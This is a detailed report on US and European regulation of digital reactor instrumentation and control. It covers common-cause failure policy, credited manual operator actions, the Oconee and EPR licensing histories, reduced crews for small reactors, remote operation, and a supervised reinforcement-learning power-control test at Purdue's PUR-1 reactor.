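| Point | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment | Assess the diversity and defense in depth of the digital system | Assess the whole facility, in as much depth as the system's importance to risk justifies |
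| 2. Method | Analyze each shared failure for each accident, using realistic assumptions | Use realistic assumptions, risk calculations or both |
| 3. Backup | Provide a diverse backup if the failure could disable a safety function | Prevent the failure, limit its effects or show that it adds little risk; otherwise, provide a diverse backup |
| 4. Displays and controls | Provide independent ones in the main control room for the most important safety functions | The same, or another approach that is comparably safe |

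The change to point 3 matters most because an applicant may now avoid installing a backup by showing that the shared failure adds little risk. The simplest way to show this is to assume the failure is certain and calculate how much the plant's risk increases. The NRC considers the increase small if the frequency of core damage rises by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity rises by less than one in ten million per year.

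This limit is hard to meet for a system the plant needs often. Suppose an event that calls for the failed system happens once in ten years. Everything else that could prevent core damage, including the crew, would then have to fail less than once in 100,000 such events. If crews fail one time in a hundred, they can't meet that limit alone.

### When a manual action counts

The position that the National Academies quoted in the 1990s accepted manual actions from the control room if operators had enough time and information. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) contains the detailed test. This guidance applies to manual actions more generally than the document it replaced, Appendix 18-A of the Standard Review Plan, which was written for digital failures.

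The applicant first compares the time available for an operator action with the time required, assuming the smallest crew the plant's license allows. The margin has to cover uncertainty and mistakes. The NRC accepts a margin equal to the time the crew would need to recover from the worst single error it could plausibly make. If the margin is less than thirty minutes, NRC staff review the action more closely and expect at least two methods of checking the time estimate.

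Response-time estimates from older plants may not apply to new screens. The NRC warns that the times in an American Nuclear Society standard came from analog controls. The society has since updated the standard as *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

The displays and controls also have to be unaffected by the failure. A hand switch is useless if its command passes through the faulty processor, so it has to connect to the pump downstream of that processor. The switch can still be digital, because the policy has never required these controls to be hardwired. Plant procedures have to call for the action, and operators have to train for it.

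When the NRC completed the original appendix, commenters asked it to credit actions outside the main control room or the emergency procedures, but the NRC staff made no change. The current guidance, however, includes criteria for actions elsewhere in the plant. The applicant has to account for factors such as travel time, lighting and communication, and test the action on the real equipment or an accurate copy.

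Finally, crews perform the action on a simulator of the plant. At an existing plant, every crew takes part. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the required margin must be less than the time available. The scenarios should cover a range of digital failures, including display failures. Afterward, the plant monitors whether crews can still perform the action but doesn't have to repeat the full validation.

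### Twenty-five minutes, then twelve and a half

In the earlier example, the crew needed eleven minutes to start the backup feedwater pump by hand and had twenty-five available. A shared software failure slows the task because the screens show a normal water level, while a separate gauge with its own sensor shows the true one. The first column of figures gives invented times for this case. The second gives times for the same case if designers add an independent low-level alarm and a procedure that takes the crew directly from the alarm to starting the pump.

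| Step | Original design, minutes | With alarm and shorter procedure, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alarms | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the right step in the procedure | 5 | 2 |
| Notice that the screen and gauge disagree, and decide which is right | 5 | 2 |
| Go to the backup controls and start the pump | 2 | 2 |
| Check the valve and confirm the flow | 2 | 2 |
| **Time required** | **15** | **9** |
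| Recovery from the worst plausible error | 6 | 6 |
| **Total, including recovery** | **21** | **15** |

The worst error here is believing the screen and moving on to another part of the procedure. The operator then needs six minutes to discover the mistake, return to the right step and start the pump. Even the original design leaves enough time, with twenty-five minutes available, but its margin is only ten minutes, so that design would get the closer review.

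Suppose the plant's six crews take 11, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 18 minutes on the simulator. Their average is 14.5 minutes, just under the estimate, and the slowest crew would need 24 minutes including the six for recovery, so the action passes. If the slowest crew had taken 20 minutes, the average would still have been below 15, but that crew would have needed 26 minutes and the action would have failed.

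Now suppose the steam generators are smaller and the crew has only twelve and a half minutes to act. The original design is too slow even if nobody makes a mistake. With the improved design, a crew that does everything right finishes in nine minutes, which leaves three and a half minutes to recover from an error when recovery takes six. Unless the designers can save at least another two and a half minutes, or show that the plant can tolerate the failure, they need a diverse automatic system.

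This could be a small relay circuit that uses its own level sensors to start the pump within seconds. It would add equipment to test and maintain, and it could start the pump unnecessarily. The designers would also have to decide which command takes priority if the two systems conflict. Operators would still normally need independent displays and controls under point 4 of the policy.

### Would the crew notice?

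The times in such an analysis are based on the assumption that the crew realizes it has to act. This is reasonable if the failure is obvious, as it was when instructors switched off the computers in the Beznau simulator and the screens went dark.

A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. The NRC warns that if emergency cooling starts in only one of its redundant divisions while the screens indicate success, an operator may take longer to correct the problem than if no start signal had been sent. An alarm system failure may leave automatic protection working but remove the cues the crew needs to know when to act by hand. A clock on each screen would let the crew see that the screen had frozen, but it wouldn't help in the feedwater example, where the screen works normally and displays a false level.

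The symptom-based procedures introduced after Three Mile Island make the crew's task easier because operators don't have to find the software error or even know that there is one. If the water is low, they start the pump. But they have to know which reading to believe, and a screen that shows a normal level in every channel looks more convincing than a single gauge that shows a low one. An independent alarm helps by drawing their attention to the gauge, and the procedure can include an instruction to trust that gauge.

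*Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) reports NRC-sponsored research on how faulty displays and control systems affect operators. The research drew on standards, published experiments, plant experience and actual digital failures, and produced guidance for reviewing how well an interface helps people detect and manage such faults. The NRC had already included this guidance in the 2020 edition of NUREG-0700, its interface guidelines.

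The frozen safety parameter displays of the 1980s, the permanent computer-fault alarm at France's N4 plants and the misleading procedure software at Beznau were milder versions of these failures. None involved a protection system failing silently during an accident, so they can't show how often a crew would recover from such a failure.

More operating experience may not settle the matter soon. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) report in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that experience with digital systems is still limited and that failures are not classified consistently.

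Simulator tests only partly fill the gap. The applicant has to choose which software failures to simulate, but the dangerous ones are those nobody has thought of. Crews in a test also expect trouble. A real shared failure would probably come during another emergency, when the operators are already busy. The NRC calls performance under high workload "fragile", because even a crew that finishes on time may have no capacity left to handle another problem.

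Still, the crew doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful. In the earlier arithmetic, shared faults made a four-channel protection system miss about one emergency in 10,000. If crews recover from nine out of ten of those failures, the system and crew together miss one in 100,000. If the same fault also corrupts the displays and crews recover from only half, the system and crew together miss one in 20,000. In this example, independent displays cut missed emergencies to a fifth without any change to the protection system.

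Operators are most reliable as the backup when they have tens of minutes to respond, the action is simple, and an independent alarm prompts them to take it. They are much less reliable when they have only a few minutes or must first work out that a normal-looking screen is wrong. Designers of some small reactors avoid the problem by not relying on operator action.

### Did the rules hold back useful upgrades?

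Companies argue that if the rules make upgrades too slow or expensive, plants will keep aging equipment that may be less safe. The extra analysis and backup equipment also address a failure that the NRC considers unlikely. Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence (2022) make part of the same case in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, which lists both software common-cause failure and slow licensing among the barriers to digital upgrades.

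In 2022, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sent the NRC a white paper seeking a change to the policy (Campbell, 2022, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*). The institute wanted applicants to be able to use risk calculations for all four points of the policy, including the independent displays and controls.

Dorman (2022) gave the staff's reply in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, the paper that went to the commissioners. He agreed that digital technology increases reliability and that the policy left too little room for risk calculations. But he wrote that experience was too limited to estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. The staff would therefore accept calculations that assumed a high probability, but for the most important systems they would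 not accept a claim that good design had made the failure rare.

Dorman also opposed using risk calculations to relax point 4. He argued that without independent displays and controls, a shared failure would leave the crew unable to operate the most important safety functions by hand. An applicant with an unusual case could still ask for an exemption. The commissioners went further and let applicants suggest another approach if the plant would be comparably safe.

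The industry's argument is convincing for systems of minor importance, where a shared failure can do little harm, and the NRC now allows a simpler assessment for them. For protection systems, the disagreement depends on how likely a hidden software error is, which nobody can measure well. A company can point to the known problems of old equipment, but it can't show that such an error is rare enough to make a backup unnecessary. The NRC staff can't show how many accidents the backup prevents, or how much safety plants have lost by postponing upgrades.

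Some of the difficulty came from the guidance itself. One commenter on the draft of the NRC's 2024 guide called the process for ranking systems by importance confusing and said it conflicted with other industry practices. The NRC staff agreed that the draft used terms inconsistently, but refused to limit the guide to safety equipment.

The NRC has since proposed to remove another obstacle. In November 2026, it published draft changes to older guidance on digital upgrades, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Some owners had read that guidance as always requiring the agency's approval before they replaced a protection system. The NRC says this reading was mistaken and that owners do not need prior approval if the upgrade meets the conditions of the existing rule on plant changes. The owner would then decide whether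 the backup was adequate, and the NRC might not examine that decision until the new system was in service.

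## Why digital upgrades took so long to license

Duke Energy asked the NRC in February 2005 for permission to install digital protection systems at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, and received it in January 2010. In Finland, the regulator was still questioning the control systems of Olkiluoto 3 in 2009, the year the unit had been due to open. In both cases, reviewers mainly asked about software quality, unfinished documents and whether one system's failure could disable another. Human factors review was seldom the main cause of delay, partly because owners who replaced protection systems tended to leave the control room almost unchanged.

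### Oconee's two applications

Oconee has three reactors, and the first began operating in 1973. Duke wanted to replace two analog systems from the 1970s, one that shuts the reactor down and one that starts emergency cooling. It chose Teleperm XS, a digital platform from the French company Areva. A platform is the general hardware and basic software a vendor uses to build a particular plant's system. The NRC had accepted Teleperm XS in May 2000, so its reviewers mainly had to judge how Duke and Areva applied it at Oconee.

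Duke submitted its first application on February 14, 2005, and withdrew it on June 22, 2006, according to the NRC's *Duke Power Company LLC, Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2006). Nuclear Engineering International reported that Areva was still designing the software and hardware specific to Oconee, and that the NRC wanted to review the final documents. Under NRC guidance, much of the case for approval comes from test reports and records of how the vendor checked its work, which can't be complete until the vendor finishes the design.

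The NRC also reopened a subject that Duke thought was closed. In March 2003, Duke submitted its diversity and defense-in-depth analysis, which examines how the plant would cope if all the digital channels failed together. The NRC issued its evaluation of the analysis on May 12, 2006, and withdrew it six days later. Hamilton (2006), in *NRC Withdrawal of the Safety Evaluation for the Oconee's Defense-in-Depth & Diversity*, wrote on Duke's behalf that the NRC had called the withdrawal purely administrative and did not intend to review the analysis again. But after Duke reapplied on January 31, 2008, the NRC staff listed diversity and defense-in-depth first among six issues that could make approval difficult.

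The staff described the list at a February 2009 meeting of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to the transcript (NRC, 2009).

| Issue | What reviewers needed to know | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity and defense in depth | Could the plant cope if one software error disabled every channel? | Independence |
| Two-way communication | Could a fault in one part of the system spread to another? | Independence |
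| Areva's software program manual | Did Areva have a sound method for developing the software? | Software quality |
| Changes to the platform | Did the approval from 2000 still fit the current hardware and software? | Software quality, outdated documents |
| Verification and validation | Had Areva checked the software thoroughly enough? | Software quality |
| Software tools used for the checks | Could reviewers trust the tools' results? | Software quality |

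The communication issue arose because Oconee's new channels exchange sensor readings so that they can ignore a broken sensor. Suppose three channels read a pressure of 2,150, 2,148 and 0 psi because the third transmitter has failed. If each channel uses the second-lowest value, 2,148, the failed transmitter can't start emergency cooling by itself. But the channels now depend on messages from one another, so the designers have to show that a corrupted message from one can't disable the others. The new design also put reactor shutdown and part of the emergency cooling logic in the same processors, whereas analog plants typically keep them apart.

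The argument over software tools was about SIVAT, a simulation program Areva wanted to use to check the shutdown software. The NRC had not reviewed SIVAT and would not let it replace the usual validation tests. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Areva had not completed its checks in line with long-standing guidance, but the NRC eventually accepted factory tests to avoid further delay.

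By February 2009, Duke had answered 113 questions from the NRC, and the staff expected to send another round. By the time the NRC approved the application, Duke had submitted 142 documents and 16 supplements. Nuclear Engineering International puts most of the blame on Duke and Areva, which departed from established guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge the alternatives. It also says that Duke was confused about how much detail the NRC wanted, and that the NRC had difficulty keeping its review plan current. The agency was still issuing new guidance on digital systems while it reviewed the application.

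About fifty-nine months passed between Duke's first application and the approval, which the NRC (2010) announced on February 1. The NRC had no application to review for nineteen of those months, between the withdrawal and the second application. Nearly five years had already passed between the acceptance of the platform and Duke's first application. After the approval, Duke took more than a year to install the system in the first reactor. It had already postponed the installation to spring 2011 because it had learned from its earlier upgrades to allow more time for turning a finished design into installation plans.

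None of the six issues concerned human factors, and reviewers had little reason to raise any. Duke reported in *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (Nuclear News, 2011) that the new equipment looked and felt like the old system, apart from a few extra lights and digital readouts.

Questions about operators came up later. When the NRC approved the upgrade, it left forty items for its inspectors to follow up, including operating procedures, alarms and indications. Simulator training and system tests then exposed problems with how crews would operate the equipment. Duke had added separate backup systems in case the digital channels failed together. Duke and the NRC had discussed these backups mainly as a question of independence, but they also affected procedures and training because they could change how operators should run the emergency cooling.

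### Three regulators object to the EPR

Olkiluoto 3 is an EPR, the large reactor that Areva also planned to build in France and Britain. The Finnish regulator, STUK, asked for more information about the reactor's instrumentation and control in December 2008, according to Areva's *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear plants, formally objected on April 16, 2009, in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). The French regulator, then called ASN, raised its concerns in October.

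On November 2, the three regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They started from the principle that if a safety system protects against the failure of a control system, the two should not fail together. They said the EPR broke this rule because its control and safety systems had "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity".

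Suppose a faulty control computer closes a feedwater valve that the safety system should reopen. If both systems send commands over the same network and the faulty computer floods that network with messages, the command to reopen the valve may never arrive.

The regulators asked for improvements, and Areva and the plants' owners agreed to change the architecture. Areva said the dispute did not call the reactor's safety into question and described the changes as adaptations to local standards. That description understates the objection, since regulators in three countries had found broadly the same problem and based their objections on a shared principle.

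France's regulator, ASN, was also concerned about the quality of one platform, SPPA T2000, a conventional industrial product that the EPR used for normal operation and for some protection functions in accidents. On October 15, 2009, ASN told EDF that it could not confirm the platform's safety for the EPR at Flamanville. It lifted its reservations after EDF did considerable further work. SPPA T2000 is a different product from Teleperm XS, the platform at Oconee.

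Regulators working through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency later examined the EPR's instrumentation. Their review covered independence, diversity, platform quality and the classification of systems by importance, but not human factors.

The countries could choose different remedies. Finland required an automatic hardwired backup in case the digital systems failed completely. The UK's HSE closed its formal objection in 2010, although some work remained, according to Energia.gr's *UK nuclear body closes regulatory issue on EPR reactor*.

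Olkiluoto 3 entered service about fourteen years late, but it's unclear how much of that delay came from instrumentation. The regulators' statement gives no estimate, and the dates of the dispute can't provide one, because a large project can be late for several reasons at once. If the pipework is two years late and the control system, built at the same time, is eighteen months late, finishing the control system on schedule wouldn't open the plant any sooner.

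The British review took at most about twenty months to settle the main design question. But HSE was assessing a proposed design, while in Finland Areva also had to build, program and test the altered system for a plant already under construction. The objection therefore probably delayed the Finnish project longer.

### From Oconee to Limerick

An NRC spokesman said in POWER's *Note on the Oconee Top Plant* that many US plants had replaced parts of their control systems, including some safety equipment, by the time Oconee finished its first installation. Few went on to replace a whole protection system. Oconee's replacement cost $250 million, according to Nuclear News. In 2026, Constellation still called its Limerick project the "first large-scale demonstration" of a digital safety upgrade at an operating US plant. The claim overlooks Oconee, but Constellation would have had more difficulty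 making it if many other plants had followed Oconee's example.

In 2018, the NRC revised its licensing guidance to offer a faster route, the Alternate Review Process. In the standard process, the NRC gives its approval after the vendor has built the equipment and tested it at the factory. NRC staff watched Oconee's factory tests in Germany in late 2008, and the NRC gave its approval more than a year later. An objection at that stage can force a vendor to redesign finished equipment. Under the alternate process, the NRC can approve the design before the factory tests, usually on the basis of a platform it has already accepted. Kovesdi and colleagues expect this to shorten the schedule and reduce the cost of late changes.

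The drawback is that reviewers have less evidence about the finished product. They must rely more on the vendor's plans and methods, and inspectors must check later that the vendor followed them.

The NRC designed this process with simple replacements in mind. According to NRC slides, the agency expected the first applications to resemble past one-for-one upgrades, such as those at Oconee, Diablo Canyon and Hope Creek. It had not identified major control room changes with significant human factors needs as likely early uses. It also hoped for one complete submission that required no further questions, but applications tended to depart from the guidance.

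Limerick's upgrade was more ambitious, with new workstations, new automation and changes to procedures. Kovesdi and colleagues describe it as the first use of human factors engineering under the alternate process. The team had finished its planning and analysis by July 2023, and the NRC had approved the upgrade by January 2026. Constellation plans to install the equipment in phases during refueling outages.

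Neither Constellation nor Kovesdi and colleagues report that human factors delayed the approval. This is only limited evidence that they didn't, because the researchers wrote before the review was over and a company announcing an approval has little reason to discuss delays. The early work with operators may have prevented late objections, but we can't tell from one project how much time that work saved.

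### When an owner doesn't have to ask first

The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets an owner change a plant without the NRC's prior approval if the change doesn't require revising the technical specifications, the part of the license that sets operating limits and testing requirements. The change must also stay within the limits of the existing safety analysis. For example, it may not increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure more than minimally, or make possible a new type of accident or a failure with a different result.

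Duke used this rule for many of its other digital upgrades at Oconee, including the turbine controls and the control rod drives. It also put Teleperm XS in the governors of the hydroelectric generators that supply the plant's emergency power. The NRC did not review any of these changes in advance, so Duke itself had to judge whether they would make operators' work harder or errors more likely.

Software can make the second condition hard to meet. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps with separate analog controllers, and its safety analysis assumes that only one pump will fail. If the owner installs the same program in both controllers, one error could stop both pumps, which the analysis doesn't cover. The owner has to show that such an error is sufficiently unlikely or ask for approval.

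The NRC's Regulatory Issue Summary (RIS) 2002-22 explains how to apply the rule to digital equipment. It endorses industry guidance that EPRI first published as a report in 1993 and that the industry later revised. In May 2018, the NRC issued a supplement to clarify that endorsement (NRC, 2018).

The draft revision of November 2026 would change both documents but not the rule itself. Headwaters Wire, summarizing the Federal Register notice, describes three changes. The NRC would remove wording that some owners had read as ruling out protection system replacements under 10 CFR 50.59. It would encourage owners to use the latest guidance, since the industry report that the 2002 document endorses dates from 2001 and the NRC had evaluated it against a 1997 review plan. It would also clarify that the supplement's method for qualitative assessments is meant for software common-cause failure. The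 public has thirty days from November 20 to comment, after which NRC staff will decide whether to issue the revision.

The draft may help fewer projects than owners hope. Duke's first application asked the NRC to change Oconee's technical specifications to accommodate the digital equipment, so the upgrade would have needed approval regardless of what the guidance said about protection systems. An owner who wanted to replace required manual tests with self-testing software would also need approval.

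The rule also relies heavily on the owner's judgment. The owner of San Onofre in California replaced the plant's steam generators under this rule, but tubes in the new ones wore out early and the plant never reopened. In 2014, the NRC's inspector general identified three issues with the agency's oversight of the owner's use of the rule. The case did not involve digital controls, but it shows that a serious design problem can go unnoticed when the owner decides a change needs no prior approval.

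### Did the delays make plants safer?

The delay in licensing Oconee's digital protection systems is better documented than any harm it did. Critics of slow licensing argue that it kept inferior analog equipment in service, and Oconee's old protection systems did run for more than six years after Duke first applied to replace them. Analog weaknesses caused shutdowns at Oconee in the 1990s, but a report for Duke recommended adding digital redundancy to the non-safety control systems, which Duke could do without waiting for the NRC.

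Experience abroad gives the critics a stronger argument. By 2010, digital protection systems were running in at least seven other countries. At the 2009 advisory committee meeting, a participant recalled that the Beznau plant in Switzerland had used Teleperm for about six years. Duke's engineers had visited Beznau, but the NRC staff reviewing the application had not contacted anyone there directly. The staff could have learned about practical problems that Duke was likely to face, but little about rare failures. Even six years without a failure would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an average of one every two years.

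The EPR is the clearest example of a review that found a real defect. The regulators objected to the original design's structure, not to a failure that had already happened, so nobody can say how likely the design was to cause an accident. But a plant whose control and safety systems can fail together may lose its protection when it needs it most, and the companies agreed to change the design.

The Oconee review is harder to defend on those grounds, because the issues on the staff's list were mainly doubts about the evidence rather than known errors in the software. The NRC could not reasonably have approved a system that Areva was still designing. But some of the later delay came from updating the eight-year-old platform approval and from new guidance issued during the review. Duke and the NRC could have avoided part of that delay by agreeing earlier on which documents the agency needed.

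The NRC's long review also failed to catch a problem with testing, because the test procedures were not available during the safety evaluation. Oconee's designers had not fully considered how the plant would carry out required tests while keeping the protection system working. Human factors specialists might have found the problem earlier by analyzing testing as a task and asking technicians to walk through it.

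## Fewer operators for small and autonomous reactors

Developers of small reactors want one crew to run several of them, sometimes from another site. The main reason is cost. If every reactor needs four licensed operators on shift, twenty 50-megawatt reactors need eighty operators to produce as much power as one 1,000-megawatt reactor does with four.

The current US staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), dates from a regulation the NRC published in July 1983. Its table sets the minimum crew according to the number of reactors at a site, how many are running and how many control rooms they have. One running reactor needs the usual four operators, and two running reactors that share a control room need five in all. The table has no entry for three or more reactors in one control room.

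### Earning an exemption

An owner whose plant doesn't fit the table can ask for an exemption. NRC staff use NUREG-1791 to review such requests, checking whether the owner's staffing plan and supporting analyses justify the proposed crew. The owner defends the crew's size with familiar analyses, such as the concept of operations, function allocation, task analysis and simulator tests.

The invented plant from the discussion of scalable reviews has six small reactors and one control room. Suppose the company proposes a crew of one supervisor and two operators, and a grid fault then trips all six reactors at once. An operator needs four minutes per reactor to confirm that it has shut down and is cooling, and the crew must finish all six checks within fifteen minutes.

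The checks take twenty-four minutes of work, and the two operators have thirty minutes between them. That leaves six minutes for alarms, phone calls and mistakes. If one operator must leave the room, the other finishes the third reactor after twelve minutes and the fourth after sixteen, which is too late. The company could add an operator, let software do some of the checks, or show that the reactors can safely wait longer. It would then test the proposed crew on a simulator in demanding scenarios.

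### NuScale's twelve reactors

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, made the best-known case for a smaller crew. It designed a plant in which up to twelve small reactors, which it calls modules, share one control room. Twelve reactors with separate control rooms and four people each would need a crew of forty-eight. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators per shift, and the NRC accepted that number when it reviewed the design. The company later proposed three, which the NRC approved in 2021.

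Halving a crew from six operators to three halves the work it can do, and a demanding simulator test is a good way to find out whether three people can keep up. A smaller crew also has fewer people to notice a mistake, which is much harder to test. If each operator independently has a 70 percent chance of spotting a misleading display, all three members of the smaller crew would miss it about 3 percent of the time, and all six members of the larger crew less than 0.1 percent of the time. An applicant would have to test far more crews than usual to detect that difference.

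In practice, a larger crew would probably help less than this, because people looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistake. But extra people do help. In two of the three cases where the computerized procedures at Beznau pointed to an inappropriate action, someone other than the supervisor caught the problem.

### Two classes of plant under Part 53

Under Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework, an applicant can propose its own crew size without an exemption. The plant's class determines what the applicant has to prove. People may have to act to bring an accident under control at an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", while a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can do so without them.

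When the NRC approves a plant's operating license, it decides whether the plant is self-reliant. To qualify, the plant must meet all five criteria in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. The table lists them in paraphrase, with invented examples of designs that would fail.

| What the applicant has to show | A design that would fail |
|---|---|
| The plant meets its safety limits without human action to mitigate an accident | An operator has to open a valve to keep a radiation release within the limit |
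| The risk assessment also meets its criteria without such action | The plant handles the standard accidents alone, but in a rarer one the analysts assume that someone refills a tank |
| The function allocation gives people no action that a safety function relies on | An operator has the job of shutting down the reactor if the automatic system fails |
| No credible human error can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure credibly requires people to operate them by hand | An operator can turn off the cooling by mistake |
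| Defense in depth doesn't need any important human action | The only backup to the automatic cooling is a hand switch |

The fourth criterion is the most demanding because it covers harmful actions as well as failures to act. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, and the crew cut them back. A plant with similar pumps could pass the first three criteria if its analysts assumed that operators would leave the pumps alone. To pass the fourth, it would need cooling that a crew cannot credibly disable, either because the cooling works by natural processes or because a lockout prevents the mistake.

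#### Licenses and staffing plans

Operators and senior operators at interaction-dependent plants need individual licenses, much as they do today. The eCFR has separate provisions for "generally licensed" operators at self-reliant plants. A general license covers everyone who meets the conditions in the regulation, so the NRC doesn't issue one to each person. Owners of both kinds of plant have to describe their operator staffing, but the owner of an interaction-dependent plant also has to show, with human factors analysis, that the number, positions and qualifications of its operators are sufficient to maintain the safety functions in every mode of operation.

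According to the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, once the NRC has approved a staffing plan, the owner must keep the staffing in the plan until it has permanently shut the plant down and removed the fuel from the reactor. The owner can seek changes under a separate provision.

The plan must also explain how the crew can get engineering advice in a situation that its procedures and training don't cover. This requirement replaces the fixed post of shift technical advisor. The advisor needs a degree in engineering or physical science, or a professional engineer's license, and under the proposed version of Part 53 could work from another location and serve several plants at once. Sharing an advisor costs little on most days, but if a storm disturbs several plants together, they may all call the same person.

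#### How much human factors work remains

A self-reliant plant should still get a human factors review, though a shorter one. Part 53 requires good human factors design wherever people help keep safety or emergency functions available. A technician who tests the valves of a passive cooling system helps keep it available, even if the system needs no operator action during an accident.

The NRC has also proposed Part 57, a separate set of licensing rules for microreactors, which are much smaller than ordinary power reactors, and for other designs with comparable risks. It took public comments until June 15, 2026. In July, Morrow and Hughes Green described the framework as still under development. A company that applies before the NRC finishes Part 57 has to use an existing framework.

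### Running a reactor from another site

The NRC's February 2026 presentation *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* listed remote and autonomous operation among the new matters agency staff expected to deal with. The NRC then published a study of each, RIL 2026-01 on remote operation in April and RIL 2026-02 on autonomous operation in May. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, had laid the groundwork for the remote operation study.

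All control rooms are remote in a sense, since operators use them to control pumps and valves elsewhere in the plant. Hughes Green and colleagues therefore use "remote operation" only for command and control of a reactor from outside its site boundary. They compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who controls the reactor | What the reactor site has | Remote operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional plant | Operators on site | Full control room | No |
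| Remote monitoring | Operators on site, while specialists elsewhere watch the data | Full control room | No |
| Remote control with local backup | Operators elsewhere | Full control room, and staff who can take over | Yes |
| Remote control without a local control room | Operators elsewhere | A few displays and controls, such as a shutdown panel, and perhaps no permanent staff | Yes |

Monitoring a reactor from off site can turn into operating it. When a specialist in the monitoring center recommends testing a valve, the local crew still decides. But if a supervisor at the center orders the crew to raise power, the supervisor is making an operating decision, even though a local operator moves the controls.

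#### Awareness, handovers and workload

Remote operators can't hear a pump vibrate or walk over to look at a leak, so they depend on cameras and additional sensors. Hughes Green and colleagues think remote operators' situation awareness may be different, though not necessarily worse, and may rely more on training and on the operator's mental model of the plant.

A local control room provides a backup but creates a handover problem. The two teams need a reliable way to tell which one has control, or each may leave an urgent action to the other. Their displays must also use the same colors and terms, as in a hybrid control room, or the team taking over could misunderstand the state of the plant.

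Hughes Green and colleagues cite evidence about workload from other industries. Studies of remote air traffic control and of shipping found that people had significant difficulty handling several locations at once. Another comparison found that remote piloting was common in open water, where sailing is slow and predictable, while skilled crews on board did most of the work near shore. A reactor is more like a ship in open water during steady operation and more like one in a crowded harbor during an emergency, so the comparison supports remote control for routine work but gives less reason to remove all on-site staff.

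#### When the connection fails

A data link that works 99.9 percent of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. Link failures would seldom coincide with plant failures if the two were independent, but one storm can both cut the link and disturb the reactor, so the operators may lose contact just when they are needed. A second network helps only if the same storm doesn't disable it too.

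Hughes Green and colleagues report that NRC staff were still considering whether to allow a safety analysis to rely on actions by remote operators. The question matters only for plants that need human action. The applicant for such a plant would have to consider the risk of a broken connection as well as the usual comparison of the time available with the time required.

The largest gap in the evidence is direct experience. Few nuclear facilities have been operated remotely, so the NRC has to draw lessons from ships and control towers. Today's plants also rely on decades of experience with training, procedures and fatigue, much of which may not apply to a remote crew.

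### What makes a reactor autonomous

Hughes Green and colleagues use *automation* for a device or system that does a job, and *autonomy* for the ability to achieve a result without direct human action. Autonomy is a matter of degree. A power drill has a little, and an aircraft's autopilot has much more. Autonomy doesn't have to come from software, so a reactor that cools itself by natural circulation has considerable autonomy even if its controls are old-fashioned switches.

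The NRC's earlier definition of an autonomous system is stricter. It requires the system to work well for long periods under significant uncertainty, with little or no communication, and to compensate for failures without outside help. Few control systems could meet it, although companies may call much simpler ones autonomous.

The tasks left to people matter most for human factors. Morrow and Hughes Green contrast a design in which the operator can only shut down the reactor with one in which the operator may have to intervene in a situation nobody planned for. Both operators need to know when to act, but the second also needs to know what the automation is doing, why, and where its limits are, and has few chances to learn this because the automation rarely requires intervention.

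RIL 2026-02 assesses what guidance the NRC will need but does not supply finished review criteria. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* surveys public information about the industry's plans and leaves the adequacy of existing guidance to possible later reports. Such plans show what designers hope to automate, but not how well people will supervise the automation. A further NRC study, on function allocation, had no publication date as of late August 2026, according to the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026).

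### The Purdue experiment

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced that a computer system had remotely and automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. PUR-1 opened in 1962 and switched to fully digital controls in 2019. Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to the power used by about ten microwave ovens. At a kilowatt per oven, a 1,000-megawatt plant produces 100,000 times as much. PUR-1 has three control rods and is cooled by natural circulation, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026).

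The system linked the PUR-1 reactor in Indiana to supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). It used a digital twin, a computer model that receives live measurements from the reactor. The researchers calculated how far an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instruction to the reactor, so nobody there had to move a rod by hand.

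They first used an ordinary control loop, which compares the measured power with a target and corrects the difference. If the target were 10 kilowatts and the reading 10.1, the loop would push the rod in slightly and check again. The team then added a reinforcement learning model, a kind of AI that learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score.

In both versions, the AI's job was to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady, much as a household thermostat does for temperature. The laboratory doesn't report the system starting the reactor, diagnosing a fault or dealing with an accident, and the reactor's own safety systems could override it throughout. That was a sensible way to run the experiment, but it means the AI was never responsible for safety.

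The announcement gives no figures for how steady the power was and doesn't compare the reinforcement learning model with the ordinary loop, so it is unclear whether the AI improved anything. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls the experiment a first for the United States, a narrower claim than the laboratory's "first time".

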